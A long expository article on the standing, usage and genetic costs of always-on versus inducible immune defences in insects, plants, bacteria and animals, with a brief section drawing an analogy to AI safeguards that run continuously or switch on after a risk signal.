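# The costs of immune defence: when organisms keep defences always on or switch them on, and what this suggests for AI safeguards

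## What are always-on and switched-on defences, and what does a defence cost?

Immune defence is the set of mechanisms by which an organism keeps parasites out, kills them or limits the harm they do. Biologists use "parasite" to mean viruses, bacteria and fungi as well as worms, ticks and the wasps that lay their eggs inside other insects. Plants face both microbes and herbivores, and they resist herbivores with spines, hairs and poisons. These defences use up material or energy that could have gone into growth or offspring, and some injure the organism that carries them. One way to limit these losses is to leave a defence off until something attacks.

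A constitutive defence is active whether or not an attacker is present. An inducible defence becomes active, or much stronger, after an attack or a sign of one. Wilson and Cotter (2013), in *Host–Parasite Interactions and the Evolution of Immune Defense*, compare constitutive defences to a standing army and inducible ones to calling up reserves. Switching on an inducible defence takes several hours to several days, according to Kamiya, Oña and colleagues (2016) in *Coevolutionary feedback elevates constitutive immune defence*. During this induction delay, the host has only its constitutive defences.

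### Examples from an insect, a plant and a bacterium

The mealworm beetle has both kinds of defence. Its blood always contains lysozyme, an enzyme that breaks down bacterial cells, and blood cells that attack invaders. Antimicrobial peptides, small proteins that kill microbes, typically appear only after the insect's receptors detect fragments of a microbe's cell wall, though in some insects a wound alone is enough to start production. To measure the peptides, researchers have to infect the insect and then wait 6 to 96 hours. Wilson and Cotter describe an experiment in which the beetles' always-on defences cleared 99.5% of the bacteria after an infection. They suggest that the peptides probably serve to kill the resistant bacteria that remain.

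Tomato plants have a visible constitutive defence, the glandular hairs (trichomes) on their leaves. When an insect damages a leaf, levels of the hormone jasmonic acid rise and turn on further defence genes. Some of these genes produce protease inhibitors, which interfere with the insect's digestion. *Plant Glandular Trichomes as Targets for Breeding or Engineering of Resistance* uses the hairs as its example of a defence that is always present and part of their chemistry as its example of an induced one.

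Phages are viruses that infect bacteria. *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, a bacterium that can infect people, has two main ways of evolving resistance to one such phage, and Watson, Pursey and colleagues (2023) studied the competition between them in *Transient eco-evolutionary dynamics early in a phage epidemic*. The first is a mutation that alters the pilus, a hair-like appendage on the cell surface to which the phage attaches, so that the phage cannot enter the cell. This defence is constitutive because the pilus stays altered whether or not phages are present. The second is CRISPR-Cas, an immune system that inserts a short piece of phage DNA, called a spacer, into the bacterium's own genome. This defence acts only on infection. When the same phage infects again, an RNA copy of the spacer guides proteins that cut the matching phage DNA.

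The model that Watson and colleagues built expresses the two costs as growth rates, and the notation makes the difference plain. Suppose an undefended cell reproduces at rate *r*. A cell with the surface mutation reproduces at *r*·e^(−*c*), where *c* is a fixed cost. A cell with CRISPR immunity reproduces at *r*·e^(−*τaV*), where *V* is the density of phages, *aV* the rate at which they reach the cell, and *τ* the toxicity of the immune response. With no phages about, *V* is zero and the CRISPR cell grows as fast as an undefended one, while the mutant still pays *c*. (This holds for *P. aeruginosa*. In some other bacteria CRISPR is costly to maintain even without phages.)

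### Between always on and switched on

Many defences have both always-on and switched-on parts. One example is phenoloxidase, an insect enzyme that converts derivatives of the amino acid tyrosine into toxic compounds called quinones and then into melanin, the dark pigment with which insects wall off parasites and harden their outer skin. Insects store the enzyme as an inactive precursor. A puncture in the skin or a piece of microbial cell wall sets off a chain of other enzymes that converts the precursor into its active form. Inhibitor proteins limit this chain because its intermediate products can poison the insect as well as the parasite.

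An uninfected insect already has some phenoloxidase activity in its blood, and infection can raise it further. Kamiya and colleagues use the enzyme to illustrate a spectrum from purely constitutive to purely induced activation. Boots and Best (2018), in *The evolution of constitutive and induced defences to infectious disease*, class the phenoloxidase cascade as a constitutive defence, whereas Wilson and Cotter include the enzyme under assays of both constitutive and induced defences.

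The same is true of plants. Tomato leaves that form after an attack can carry more hairs than earlier ones. Wild tobacco (*Nicotiana attenuata*) contains nicotine before anything has bitten it, yet *Diverting the Flux of the JA Pathway in Nicotiana attenuata* counts nicotine among the plant's inducible compounds. The baseline nicotine protects the plant. In a field trial in *Nicotine's Defensive Function in Nature*, herbivores did more damage to plants engineered to lack nicotine than to ordinary ones. When the researchers treated the nicotine-free plants with methyl jasmonate, a compound related to the wound hormone, damage fell to the ordinary level because one or more other inducible compounds made up for the missing constitutive nicotine.

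Researchers also disagree on how to define constitutive and induced defences. Boots and Best call a defence constitutive if it prevents infection and induced if it acts after infection has occurred. Skin and antibodies are classified the same way under this definition as under one based on timing. The beetle's lysozyme is not. It is constitutive by timing because it is always present, but induced by Boots and Best's definition because it kills bacteria that have already entered the blood. Timing is the better criterion for studying costs because it determines when the organism bears them.

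### Fitness, and why a free defence would stay on

Lost eggs, slower growth and a shorter life are measured in different units, so biologists convert them into fitness, the contribution that an organism or genotype makes to later generations relative to others in its population. Few experiments measure all of fitness. Researchers instead count a plant's seeds, a fly's offspring or a bacterium's cell divisions, and whether they detect a cost can depend on which measure they choose.

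Wilson and Cotter describe two experiments on dung flies that suggest defence has a cost. In one, researchers made females mate with several males for twelve generations. The males evolved larger testes, and the flies had less phenoloxidase activity, as one would expect if reproduction and immunity compete for resources. In the other, researchers bred flies for high phenoloxidase. These flies laid more eggs in their first clutch but died sooner when starved, so counting only the first clutch would have missed the cost.

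The usual argument for expecting defences to have a cost is that organisms switch them off. Lazzaro (2015) argues in *Adenosine Signaling and the Energetic Costs of Induced Immunity* that if immunity were free, organisms would deploy it constantly for maximum protection. Boots and Best similarly argue that without costs of any kind, every individual should have maximal defence. *The evolutionary costs of immunological maintenance and deployment* (McKean, Yourth and colleagues, 2008) notes that mathematical models of inducible defence must also include a cost, because otherwise they would predict that the defence stays on.

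The argument is sound, but it doesn't establish how large the cost is or whether it comes from energy use or self-injury. It is also weaker for defences that an organism cannot build in advance. A bacterium has no spacer from a phage it has never encountered, so even if CRISPR immunity had no cost, the bacterium would have to wait until it was infected to acquire one.

A second argument for a cost is that most populations contain both resistant and susceptible individuals. If resistance had no cost, natural selection should have removed the susceptible ones long ago. But McKean and colleagues also discuss another explanation for why they persist. Parasites have short generations, and if they keep adapting to whichever host genotype is common, no genotype stays the best for long. Variation in resistance alone is therefore weak evidence of a cost, and the case has to rest on experiments.

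### Standing, usage and genetic costs

The standing cost of a defence is what it costs when there is no attack, including the upkeep of whatever detects attackers. The usage cost is what it costs when activated, including damage to the defender. The genetic cost is the loss in growth, reproduction or competitive ability that an organism inherits along with stronger defence. Specialists more often call these "maintenance", "deployment" and "evolutionary" costs.

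These categories overlap. McKean and colleagues draw two separate distinctions. Maintenance and deployment costs differ in when they arise, while physiological and evolutionary costs differ in whether they appear within an individual's body or as an inherited difference between genotypes. If a strain of flies inherits extra blood cells and therefore grows poorly even where there are no parasites, that cost is both an evolutionary cost and a maintenance cost.

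Inducible defences probably have standing costs as well as usage costs, because they need receptors and signalling proteins before any attack comes. Phenoloxidase also needs a store of precursor. These standing costs may be small compared with the cost of running the full response. In their model, Boots and Best assign standing costs to constitutive defences and usage costs to inducible ones, an assumption they call deliberately simplistic.

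Usage cost is the easiest to measure, because an experimenter can trigger the response at will. A live parasite does damage of its own, so researchers often inject something harmless that the immune system still recognises, such as dead bacteria or lipopolysaccharide, a component of bacterial cell walls. In one experiment that Wilson and Cotter report, male field crickets injected with lipopolysaccharide called less each day and died earlier than untreated males. In plants, researchers can apply a wound hormone such as methyl jasmonate without any herbivore and count seeds. *The Only African Wild Tobacco, Nicotiana africana* reports that wild tobacco with methyl jasmonate on its roots produced about a quarter fewer seeds than untreated plants.

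Experiments that inject bacteria also need a control for the injury caused by the needle. McKean and colleagues gave female fruit flies live bacteria, heat-killed bacteria, a prick with a sterile needle or nothing. Among flies on limited food, the prick alone reduced the number of offspring about as much as the bacteria did, so a researcher who compared only flies given bacteria with untreated flies would have mistaken the effect of the wound for an effect of the immune response. Even this design does not separate the two effects completely, because insects produce some antimicrobial peptides in response to wounding.

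Standing cost is harder to isolate because researchers can't remove it by withholding an injection. Much of the evidence is indirect. Wilson and Cotter infer a standing cost from animals that raise their baseline defences when parasites are likely, such as in crowds, and lower them when the danger passes. They also cite animals whose defences weaken during another demanding activity. Male wolf spiders, for example, drum on the ground to attract mates, and drumming males show weaker antibacterial activity when there are females to court. These observations are consistent with a standing cost but don't show how large it is.

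Immunity and reproduction can even be positively correlated across individuals despite a trade-off between them, because an animal in good condition may sustain both strong immunity and many young. In one lizard species, females that mate with several males have higher reproductive costs and a stronger inflammatory response than females that mate with one. Experimenters get around this problem by making animals put more resources into one activity and measuring the effect on the other. When researchers gave male fruit flies more mates, the flies became worse at clearing bacteria from their blood.

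To measure a genetic cost, researchers need to compare families or track changes over generations. McKean and colleagues compared 40 families of fruit flies, with all members of a family sharing an identical half of their genome. They counted the offspring of uninfected females from each family and the bacteria carried by infected females from the same family. When food was limited, the more resistant families had fewer offspring, but with unlimited yeast this relation disappeared. Because the offspring counts came from uninfected flies, this is a standing cost as well as a genetic one, and it depends on the environment.

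The other method is selection. Researchers expose a population to a parasite in every generation, breed from the survivors, and then compare their descendants with unselected relatives when no parasite is present. Lazzaro recounts that fruit flies that evolved resistance to parasitic wasps in this way competed poorly as larvae when food was short. As a further check, Ye, Chenoweth and McGraw (2009), in *Effective but Costly, Evolved Mechanisms of Defense against a Virulent Opportunistic Pathogen*, stopped the selection, and their flies rapidly lost the resistance. Researchers can also combine methods. In *Drosophila melanogaster Selection for Survival of Bacillus cereus Infection*, they bred resistant flies and then gave some of them dead spores, so that flies without spores showed the standing cost and flies with spores showed the added cost of an active response.

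Evidence of this kind is scarcer than the theory suggests. Usage costs are well established, but *A genotypic trade‐off between constitutive resistance to viral infection* argues that theorists typically assume a genetic cost in the absence of disease, while few experiments meet the criteria for showing one. Models of when a defence should stay on depend on that genetic cost.

### Where the questions came from

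Plant ecologists took up these questions first. In the 1970s Feeny, and Rhoades and Cates, proposed that a plant's defences should depend on how easily herbivores find it. Herbivores will find trees and other large or long-lived plants, so these plants should have permanent defences such as tannins, whose effect grows with the dose. Small, short-lived plants often go unnoticed, so they have less reason to defend themselves heavily. According to *Phylogenetic relatedness and host plant growth form influence gene expression*, they should tend towards induced defences. Optimal defence theory applied similar reasoning within a single plant, which should defend each part according to its value, its risk of attack and the cost of defending it.

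The study of animals followed in the 1990s. Almost nothing was known then about how immune function varied among wild animals, according to *Understanding immune function as a pace of life trait requires environmental context*, and most information came from zoo animals and poultry. Sheldon and Verhulst (1996) gave the new field its name in *Ecological immunology*. They proposed that an individual's immune response is optimised against the other demands on the individual, which made the cost of immunity something to measure in its own right.

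### The comparison with AI safeguards

Developers of AI systems face a similar decision. A safeguard is any measure that prevents, detects or limits harm from an AI system. Some safeguards run all the time, and others start or tighten only after a risk signal, such as a flagged request, a test result or an incident. The alignment tax is the extra cost, delay or lost performance that comes from making a system safe. The comparison with biology is meant to help developers decide which safeguards to keep on at all times and which can wait for a risk signal without the delay allowing more harm than the waiting saves.

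## How much does immune defence cost an animal?

The easiest cost to measure is energy. An animal at rest uses energy at a fairly steady rate, called its resting metabolic rate, which researchers usually estimate from its oxygen consumption. If they trigger an immune response and the rate rises, the increase is a usage cost.

These experiments, too, use harmless challenges. Tyler, Adams and Mallon (2006), in *An immune response in the bumblebee, Bombus terrestris leads to increased food*, consider this necessary for separating the cost of immunity from that of disease. Besides lipopolysaccharide, researchers inject sheep's red blood cells or latex beads, or insert a piece of nylon. But a harmless particle may provoke a weaker response than a live parasite would. Rauw (2012), in *Immune response from a resource allocation perspective*, describes mice that used more oxygen after such an injection.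 The researchers who ran that experiment expected bacteria or parasites to cost the animals far more.

### Energy

Fever raises energy use by 7–15% for each degree Celsius, depending on the species, according to figures Rauw collects. A two-degree fever would therefore add very roughly 15–30%. Milder illness raises energy use less. *Effect of influenza vaccination on resting metabolic rate and c-reactive protein concentrations* (Parker, Sadhir and colleagues, 2023) cites a study of male university students whose resting metabolic rate was 8% higher while they had mild respiratory infections. For someone who burns 1,400 kilocalories a day at rest, that is about 110 extra. In severe infections the rise can reach 55%, according to work that Tyler and colleagues cite. All of these people were ill, so the figures include any effect of the disease itself on energy use, as well as the energy used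 by immune defence.

Vaccination produces an immune response without the disease. Parker and colleagues measured 17 healthy young adults before a flu vaccination and two and seven days after. By the second day, C-reactive protein, a blood marker of inflammation, had roughly doubled, but resting metabolic rate had not detectably changed. The individual results for the 14 people with valid readings on both days average about 1,450 kilocalories a day before the vaccine and 1,438 two days after.

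The response may still have had a cost. The vaccine is a weak stimulus, the participants had all had flu vaccinations before, and the method cannot reliably detect a change much smaller than 6%. The researchers also took no reading on the first day, and two older studies of typhoid vaccine found a rise within eight hours of injection.

An experiment on Pallas's long-tongued bat, a nectar feeder that weighs about ten grams, shows how much the energy cost of an immune response depends on when it is measured. Cabrera-Martínez, Herrera M. and Cruz-Neto (2018), in *The energetic cost of mounting an immune response for Pallas's long-tongued bat*, injected seven bats with lipopolysaccharide and six with saline. An hour later, resting metabolic rate had risen by 63% in the bats given lipopolysaccharide and 15% in those given saline. After four hours the groups no longer differed. The whole response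 used 0.73 kilojoules, about 2% of a bat's estimated daily energy use. The researchers calculate that a bat could recover this energy by visiting three or four flowers beyond the roughly 183 it needs each night.

The same kind of injection costs the fish-eating bat *Myotis vivesi* 12–15% of its daily energy. For tuco-tucos, which are South American burrowing rodents, the response to sheep's red blood cells comes to about 15%, according to a study that Bonneaud, Wilson and Seebacher (2016) cite in *Immune-Challenged Fish Up-Regulate Their Metabolic Scope to Support Locomotion*. Most researchers report only the rise in metabolic rate at rest, and it varies widely:

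| Animal | Challenge | Rise in metabolic rate at rest | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great tit | Sheep's red blood cells | Nearly 9% | Rauw |
| Cabbage white butterfly (pupa) | Nylon implant | Nearly 8% | Rauw |
| House sparrow | Phytohaemagglutinin, a plant protein that stimulates immune cells | 29% | Rauw |
| House sparrow | Lipopolysaccharide | None to about 40% | Cabrera-Martínez and colleagues |
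| Zebra finch | Lipopolysaccharide | None to about 14% | Cabrera-Martínez and colleagues |
| House mouse | Lipopolysaccharide | None | Cabrera-Martínez and colleagues |
| Brown rat | Lipopolysaccharide | About 10–14% | Cabrera-Martínez and colleagues |
| Fish-eating bat | Lipopolysaccharide | 185% | Cabrera-Martínez and colleagues |

Some of this spread comes from differences in method. Doses of lipopolysaccharide ranged from 0.1 to 5 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, and researchers took measurements at different times and against different baselines. But some of it probably reflects real differences between animals. Cabrera-Martínez and colleagues note that responses vary within a species even when animals receive the same dose from the same batch.

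Oxygen measurements also miss some of the costs of immune defence. Immune responses use protein as well as energy, and people with sepsis can lose up to a fifth of their body's protein, according to research that Tyler and colleagues cite. Some of the chemicals that kill parasites also harm the host. Moret (2003), in *Explaining variable costs of the immune response*, counts this harm among the main lines of evidence that immunity is costly. Oxygen measurements would detect it only through the energy the animal uses to repair the damage.

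Physiologists know much less about standing costs. Nearly all animals rely on innate immunity, a general-purpose defence, but Rauw reports that nobody has definitively measured what it costs to keep it always on. In one study of wild white-footed mice, maintaining the immune system cost very little, but mounting a response cost a significant amount. Building the system may cost more. Vertebrates destroy an estimated 95% of their maturing T cells, the white blood cells that recognise particular parasites, because the cells fail the body's checks.

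### Survival, weight and growth

An animal that uses more energy on immune defence may be able to make up for it by eating more. Tyler and colleagues injected 25 bumblebee workers with lipopolysaccharide, which triggers an immune response, and 25 with saline, and gave them all unlimited honey water. Over nearly two weeks, the bees given lipopolysaccharide consumed 7.5% more energy than the others and were just as active. The estimate is rough because the bees lived in boxes of five and the researchers could only measure consumption per box. It also doesn't cover protein, because the bees added a sticky resin to their pollen dishes, which spoiled the measurements.

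In *Survival for Immunity*, Moret and Schmid-Hempel (2000) prevented bees from eating more. They injected 300 workers from nine colonies with saline, lipopolysaccharide, latex beads, or both lipopolysaccharide and beads. The bees had sugar water for one hour and then no food. Those that received only saline lived for 20.8 hours on average. Those that received lipopolysaccharide or beads died at 1.56 to 1.75 times the rate of the controls, and those that received both died even faster.

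The paper's abstract describes this as a 50 to 70% reduction in survival. That figure reflects a ratio of death rates, and the bees lost a smaller share of their lifespan. If a bee's risk of dying stayed constant, a death rate 1.75 times as high would shorten its average life by about 43%. A starving bee's risk presumably rises with time, which would make the loss smaller still.

In a separate test, Moret and Schmid-Hempel gave bees unlimited sugar water and followed them for 72 hours. These bees survived as well as the controls, even at ten times the dose of lipopolysaccharide or a hundred times the dose of beads. The injections were therefore not poisonous in themselves, and they reduced survival only when food was short. A starving bee cannot replace the energy that its immune system uses, so it has to draw on the reserves that keep it alive. Wild bumblebees face this problem because rain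 and cold often stop them from foraging, and a worker without food lasts only 20 to 30 hours.

An immune response may harm even well-fed bees in ways that survival counts don't measure. Tyler and colleagues cite experiments in which immune-challenged bees did poorly on memory tests, but not when they could eat more protein. *Immune-cognitive system connectivity reduces bumblebee foraging success in complex multisensory floral environments* reports that a single injection of lipopolysaccharide made bumblebees worse at foraging for at least seven days. A colony needs the nectar its foragers collect to grow, so worse foraging could matter more than a small increase in appetite.

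Mosquitofish lost weight or gained less when their immune systems were challenged. Bonneaud and colleagues tested whether an immune response is limited by how fast the body can turn food into usable energy or by how much food it has to use. They injected ten fish with lipopolysaccharide, nine with sheep's red blood cells and ten with saline, then measured their oxygen use at rest and while swimming hard. If the speed of conversion were the limit, fish mounting an immune response should have had less capacity left for swimming. After two days, the lipopolysaccharide group had more spare capacity than the controls. But over a week these fish lost about 4% of their weight, while the controls gained 8%. The fish given sheep's cells gained only 5%, although their resting metabolic rate on the seventh day was no higher than that of the controls. The researchers conclude that the fish were probably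 limited by their ability to get or use food.

Immune defence can also slow a young animal's growth. Thompson González, Freedberg and colleagues (2025), in *Costs and constraints of cellular immune activity during development*, followed 41 wild juvenile blue monkeys in Kenya for eight months and collected 614 urine samples. From these they measured neopterin, a substance that immune cells release when active, and estimated each monkey's energy balance and lean body mass. When a monkey had high neopterin in one sample, it tended to have gained less lean mass by the next, which on average came two weeks later. The link weakened as the interval between samples grew, and it was absent from one month to the next, apparently because the monkeys caught up.

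This study was observational, and the researchers didn't know which monkeys were infected, so low neopterin could mean that a monkey was healthy or that it was too weak to respond. But a study of Shuar children in Ecuador, cited by Thompson González and colleagues, found a similar pattern. Among thinner children, acute inflammation was associated with a 49% drop in growth over one week. Children with more body fat showed no such drop, and the effect did not last over longer periods. But in the same children, immune activity against parasitic infection was associated with slower growth over 3 and 20 months, so catching up may depend on how long the response lasts.

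### Flies bred for resistance

A genetic cost should appear even in animals that no parasite has attacked. Some of the clearest evidence comes from fruit flies and parasitoid wasps. The wasp lays an egg inside a fly larva, and the young wasp eventually kills its host unless the fly's blood cells surround and destroy the egg. In *Trade-off between parasitoid resistance and larval competitive ability in Drosophila-melanogaster*, Kraaijeveld and Godfray (1997) report that the larvae of flies bred for resistance to the wasp *Asobara tabida* competed less well for food, even when no wasp had attacked them.

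Fellowes, Kraaijeveld and Godfray (1998), in *Trade-off associated with selection for increased ability to resist parasitoid attack*, did the same with a second wasp, *Leptopilina boulardi*. They bred four populations for resistance and kept four others as controls. In five generations, the share of selected flies that survived an attack rose from about 0.5% to between 40% and 50%. But when larvae were moderately or severely crowded, fewer selected larvae survived than controls.

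The resistant larvae have about twice the density of blood cells, according to *Basis of the trade-off between parasitoid resistance and larval competitive ability*. They also eat more slowly, as Fellowes, Kraaijeveld and Godfray (1999) report in *Association between feeding rate and parasitoid resistance in Drosophila melanogaster*. One explanation is that the larvae put scarce resources into blood cells rather than feeding.

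*Parallel and costly changes to cellular immunity underlie the evolution of parasitoid* reports a later selection experiment in which three fruit fly species all evolved resistance, but all survived much less well when they had to compete for scarce food. Two of the species became resistant by making more blood cells. *D. melanogaster*, the species in the earlier experiments, instead moved existing cells from its tissues into circulation, so the resources needed to make extra cells can't fully explain its lower survival.

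Using this defence also harms flies. In *The relative fitness of Drosophila melanogaster (Diptera, Drosophilidae) that have successfully defended*, Fellowes, Kraaijeveld and Godfray (1999) report that adults that had killed a wasp egg as larvae, and still carried it, were smaller, and that the females laid significantly fewer eggs. These differences combine the effect of the response with any harm that the wasp did before it died.

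Selection experiments can overstate the genetic cost of resistance, because harmful mutations may spread along with the resistance genes when researchers breed from only a few survivors. Researchers can check for this by also breeding lines for susceptibility. If both sets of lines get worse, resistance is not the cause. *Successfully resisting a pathogen is rarely costly in Daphnia magna* (Labbé, Vale and Little, 2010) reviews earlier experiments on invertebrates, including one on malaria mosquitoes in which lines bred for resistance and lines bred for susceptibility showed the same effect. It also notes that the cost in Kraaijeveld and Godfray's flies appeared only at the lowest food levels.

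### Animals that resist at no visible cost

Labbé and colleagues reviewed 22 tests for a genetic cost, 12 of which found one in at least one trait. Eight of the nine tests for a usage cost found one. The true proportions may be lower, because journals may favour studies that find a cost.

In their own experiments, the researchers mostly found no cost. They studied *Daphnia magna*, a water flea a few millimetres long, and *Pasteuria ramosa*, a bacterium that sterilises it and then kills it. They exposed water fleas to bacterial spores and compared those that stayed uninfected with unexposed animals. In the first experiment, they exposed 560 animals from four clones. Three clones showed no clear cost. Animals from the fourth, a susceptible clone, died sooner and had fewer offspring, but only after the highest dose of the more infective strain. In a second experiment, with 320 animals, up to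 four exposures made no difference to survival or reproduction. A third, with 360 animals at three temperatures, also showed no cost.

Labbé and colleagues also reanalysed two data sets from experiments with other aims, and these did suggest a cost. In one, animals that were exposed but stayed uninfected died faster than unexposed ones. In the other, animals died faster after a high dose than after a lower one, but there was no unexposed group. An earlier study of the same species also found extra deaths.

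The results make a large, general cost unlikely in this species. They are less informative about small costs, because the method probably favours a low estimate. Some uninfected animals may have met few spores and so had little to fight. The animals that struggled most to fight off the spores may have become infected, which would exclude them from the comparison.

A freshwater snail, *Potamopyrgus*, provides better evidence that resistance can have no cost. The snail is still resistant to one of its parasites more than a century after people introduced it to places where that parasite does not live. If resistance were costly, natural selection should have weakened it. In a freshwater isopod (a relative of the woodlouse), the response to a parasitic worm is costly in populations that have never met the worm, but apparently not in those that have evolved alongside it. Experiments that pair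 a host with an unfamiliar parasite may therefore overestimate the usual cost in nature.

### Could the cost be hidden?

One explanation for the null results is that animals use less energy elsewhere when they mount an immune response, so their total energy use stays the same. Some evidence supports this. Parker and colleagues cite mice that compensated for a mild immune challenge by putting less energy into digestion and reproduction. The students with respiratory infections had 10% less testosterone while they were ill, and blue monkeys with more immune activity spent more time resting. But Parker and colleagues offer the same explanation for their vaccinated volunteers without having measured digestion or reproduction. Unless researchers measure the functions that supposedly used less energy, they can use this explanation to dismiss any null result.

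Another reply is that the cost appears only under scarcity. The starved bumblebees and crowded fly larvae fit this well, as do McKean and colleagues' flies, whose more resistant families had fewer offspring only when food was limited. The water fleas don't fit, since they had little food in all three main experiments and were also under heat stress at the highest temperature. The monkeys don't fit neatly either, since even those with the lowest energy balance showed no loss of monthly growth when immune activity was high.

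The cost of immune defence can also be harder to detect when food is scarce. Thompson González and colleagues found more immune activity in monkeys with better energy balance and more lean mass, which suggests that animals in poor condition mount weaker responses. A hungry monkey may save energy at a greater risk of disease, and measuring its growth or metabolism would not reveal this trade-off. Bumblebees seem to do the opposite. Tyler and colleagues cite an experiment in which severe food restriction did not weaken the bees' ability to wall off a foreign object, and they suggest that a hungry bee takes energy from other functions to keep its defences at full strength.

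### How large is the cost, and how much does it vary?

After a harmless immune challenge, most measured rises in resting metabolic rate are between zero and about 40%, and the rise may last only hours. The few estimates for a whole day's energy range from 2% to 15%. Severe infection can raise resting metabolic rate by more than half. These ranges are so wide that a figure from one species is a poor guide to another.

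These percentages don't convert into a loss of fitness at any fixed rate. An injection that makes a bumblebee drink some extra honey water when food is plentiful can shorten its life by hours when it has no food. A cost that appears only in bad conditions matters to evolution in proportion to how often those conditions occur. Bumblebees face them in every spell of bad weather, but nobody has measured how often most of the other animals here do.

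The evidence is strongest for usage costs. Some species do have genetic costs, though only about half of the tests in Labbé and colleagues' survey found one. The standing cost is the least certain, and in most of these animals it could be close to zero or large enough to matter.

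## What does defence cost a plant, and which parts does it defend most?

Plant biologists can often change one defence without altering the rest of the plant. They add or silence a single gene, grow the altered plants beside otherwise identical ones, and count the seeds. In a plant that lives for one season, a seed count is close to a lifetime measure of fitness. Researchers who study animals can seldom isolate a defence in this way, which is one reason why standing costs are so uncertain.

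### The cost of one resistance gene

*Fitness costs of R-gene-mediated resistance in Arabidopsis thaliana* (Tian, Traw, Chen and colleagues, 2003) used this method on *RPM1*, a resistance gene (R gene) in *Arabidopsis*, a small weed that is the standard laboratory plant. An R gene encodes a receptor that recognises a molecule from a particular parasite and sets off a defensive response. *RPM1* protects against the bacterium *Pseudomonas syringae*. In a field experiment, plants with the gene had lighter shoots and 9% less seed than plants without it, even without infection, according to *Transgenic Arabidopsis thaliana containing increased levels of ATP and sucrose*.

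This is a standing cost, and it apparently comes from detection itself, which is how *New tools for characterizing early brown stem rot disease resistance signaling* interprets it. But a seed count can't show whether the cost came from the receptor or from a weak response that the receptor set off when no parasite was there.

The measured fitness losses can't be typical of all R genes. *Genetic architecture and pleiotropy shape costs of Rps2-mediated resistance in Arabidopsis thaliana* (MacQueen, Sun and Bergelson, 2016) points out that the *Arabidopsis* genome has 149 R genes, and that those measured each lower fitness by 5–10%. If every gene lowered fitness by 5% and the losses multiplied, a plant with all 149 would have about one two-thousandth of the fitness of a plant with none. The R genes that researchers had tested by then were all ones that susceptible plants lack altogether. Genes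 that every plant keeps in some form may lower fitness much less.

R genes can also do a plant more good than harm. *Hybrid Incompatibility of the Plant Immune System* reports an experiment in which infected *Arabidopsis* plants with another R gene, *RPS5*, had 9.6–32% higher fitness, measured by total seed pod length, than infected plants without it. Some wild *Arabidopsis* plants also carry a form of the gene *ACD6* that slows growth but protects against many pathogens. About 20% of *Arabidopsis* plants worldwide have it, according to Weigelworld's *Two papers on GWAS and fitness trade-off published in Nature* (2010). It would probably not be so common unless the protection often outweighed the slower growth.

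### Tobacco with and without an inhibitor

Few experiments measure the cost and benefit of the same defence in the same unit. Zavala and Baldwin (2004) did so in *Fitness benefits of trypsin proteinase inhibitor expression in Nicotiana attenuata*. They studied wild tobacco and its inhibitors of trypsin, an enzyme caterpillars use to digest protein. One natural type of the plant, from Utah, makes the inhibitors, and the researchers silenced the gene for them partly in one line and more thoroughly in another. A second type, from Arizona, has a mutation that stops it from making any, and they gave one line a working copy of the gene.

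They then put one newly hatched hornworm caterpillar (*Manduca sexta*) on each plant in the attacked group and let it feed for 11 days. Finally, they counted the seed capsules on 28 plants for each combination of line and treatment.

| Plant line | Inhibitor | Capsules if unattacked | Capsules if attacked | Loss from attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utah, unaltered | High | 33 | 15 | 54% |
| Utah, gene partly silenced | Intermediate | 34 | About 11 | 68% |
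| Utah, gene mostly silenced | Low | 44 | 4 | 91% |
| Arizona, gene restored | High | 35 | 23 | 35% |
| Arizona, natural mutant | None | 49 | 17 | 65% |

Without caterpillars, plants with high levels of inhibitor produced 25% fewer capsules than their low-inhibitor relatives in the Utah type and 29% fewer in the Arizona type. With caterpillars, the high-inhibitor plants produced more. Caterpillars on plants with little or no inhibitor grew 21–45% heavier than those on high-inhibitor plants and moved up to the young leaves a day or two sooner. Across all the lines, each extra gram of caterpillar was associated with about 13 fewer capsules.

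An inducible defence can have a large cost even when nothing is attacking the plant. The unaltered Utah plants make some inhibitor before any attack, then increase it fourfold in a leaf that a caterpillar is eating. When nothing attacked them, they still had a quarter fewer capsules than the mostly silenced line. The cost doesn't seem to rise in proportion to the amount of inhibitor, because the partly silenced line made clearly less inhibitor than the unaltered plants but had almost as few capsules.

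The restored Arizona line, in which the inhibitor is always on, lost the smallest share of its capsules to caterpillars. Because the two types of tobacco also differ in other genes, only comparisons within a type are safe, and this result isn't evidence that an always-on defence works better than a switched-on one.

The experiment also took place in a greenhouse, with each plant in its own pot. This may have led to an underestimate of the inhibitor's cost, since earlier work had found large costs when tobacco plants that make it compete with neighbours. The benefit may have been underestimated too, because in the wild a predatory bug eats hornworms while they are small, and the inhibitor keeps them small for longer. Zavala and Baldwin accept that only field experiments can show whether the benefit outweighs the cost.

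Their method does avoid a problem with the older experiments that triggered tobacco's defences with methyl jasmonate. The hormone changes much in the plant besides its defences, so Zavala and Baldwin expect such experiments to overestimate the cost of resistance.

### The cost of an attack

In *The Price of the Induced Defense Against Pests*, Garcia, Martinez and colleagues (2021) combined 209 measurements from 46 studies of 44 plant species and 46 species of insects and mites. For each measurement, they divided the difference between infested and uninfested plants by the standard deviation, so that they could compare traits such as leaf area and seed weight. Infestation reduced growth by 0.88 standard deviations, photosynthesis by 1.03 and reproduction by 0.83, but had no detectable effect on carbohydrate content. A reduction of 0.83 means that the average infested plant did worse than roughly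 80% of the uninfested ones.

Despite the paper's title, the figures from this meta-analysis give the total cost of being attacked, and the usage cost of the defence is an unknown part of that. An infested plant loses leaf tissue or sap as well as whatever it spends on its response, and comparing it with a clean plant measures both losses together. In the tobacco experiment, the same comparison would assign the highest "price of defence", 91%, to the Utah line with the least inhibitor.

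Some of its findings bear on defence. Infestations that were light or lasted ten days or less had no detectable effect on growth. Insects that suck sap or cell contents reduced growth more than insects that chew leaves, although chewers remove more tissue. Garcia and colleagues suggest that sucking insects provoke a stronger response throughout the plant. That would be a usage cost, but the lost sap and the damaged tissue they leave behind could also explain the difference.

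A switched-on defence may go on costing the plant after the attack ends. Lencioni, Massatti and colleagues (2024), in *The Cost of Self-Defense*, studied Arizona willow, a rare shrub that elk and livestock browse. Shrubs behind fences that the US Forest Service first put up in 1995 had 16.6% lower levels of phenolic glycosides, a group of defensive chemicals, than unfenced shrubs nearby. When the researchers fenced 35 other willows in New Mexico and Utah for a single season, they detected no fall. They cite mountain birch, which takes about two years to reverse a switched-on defence, whereas some non-woody plants take days or hours.

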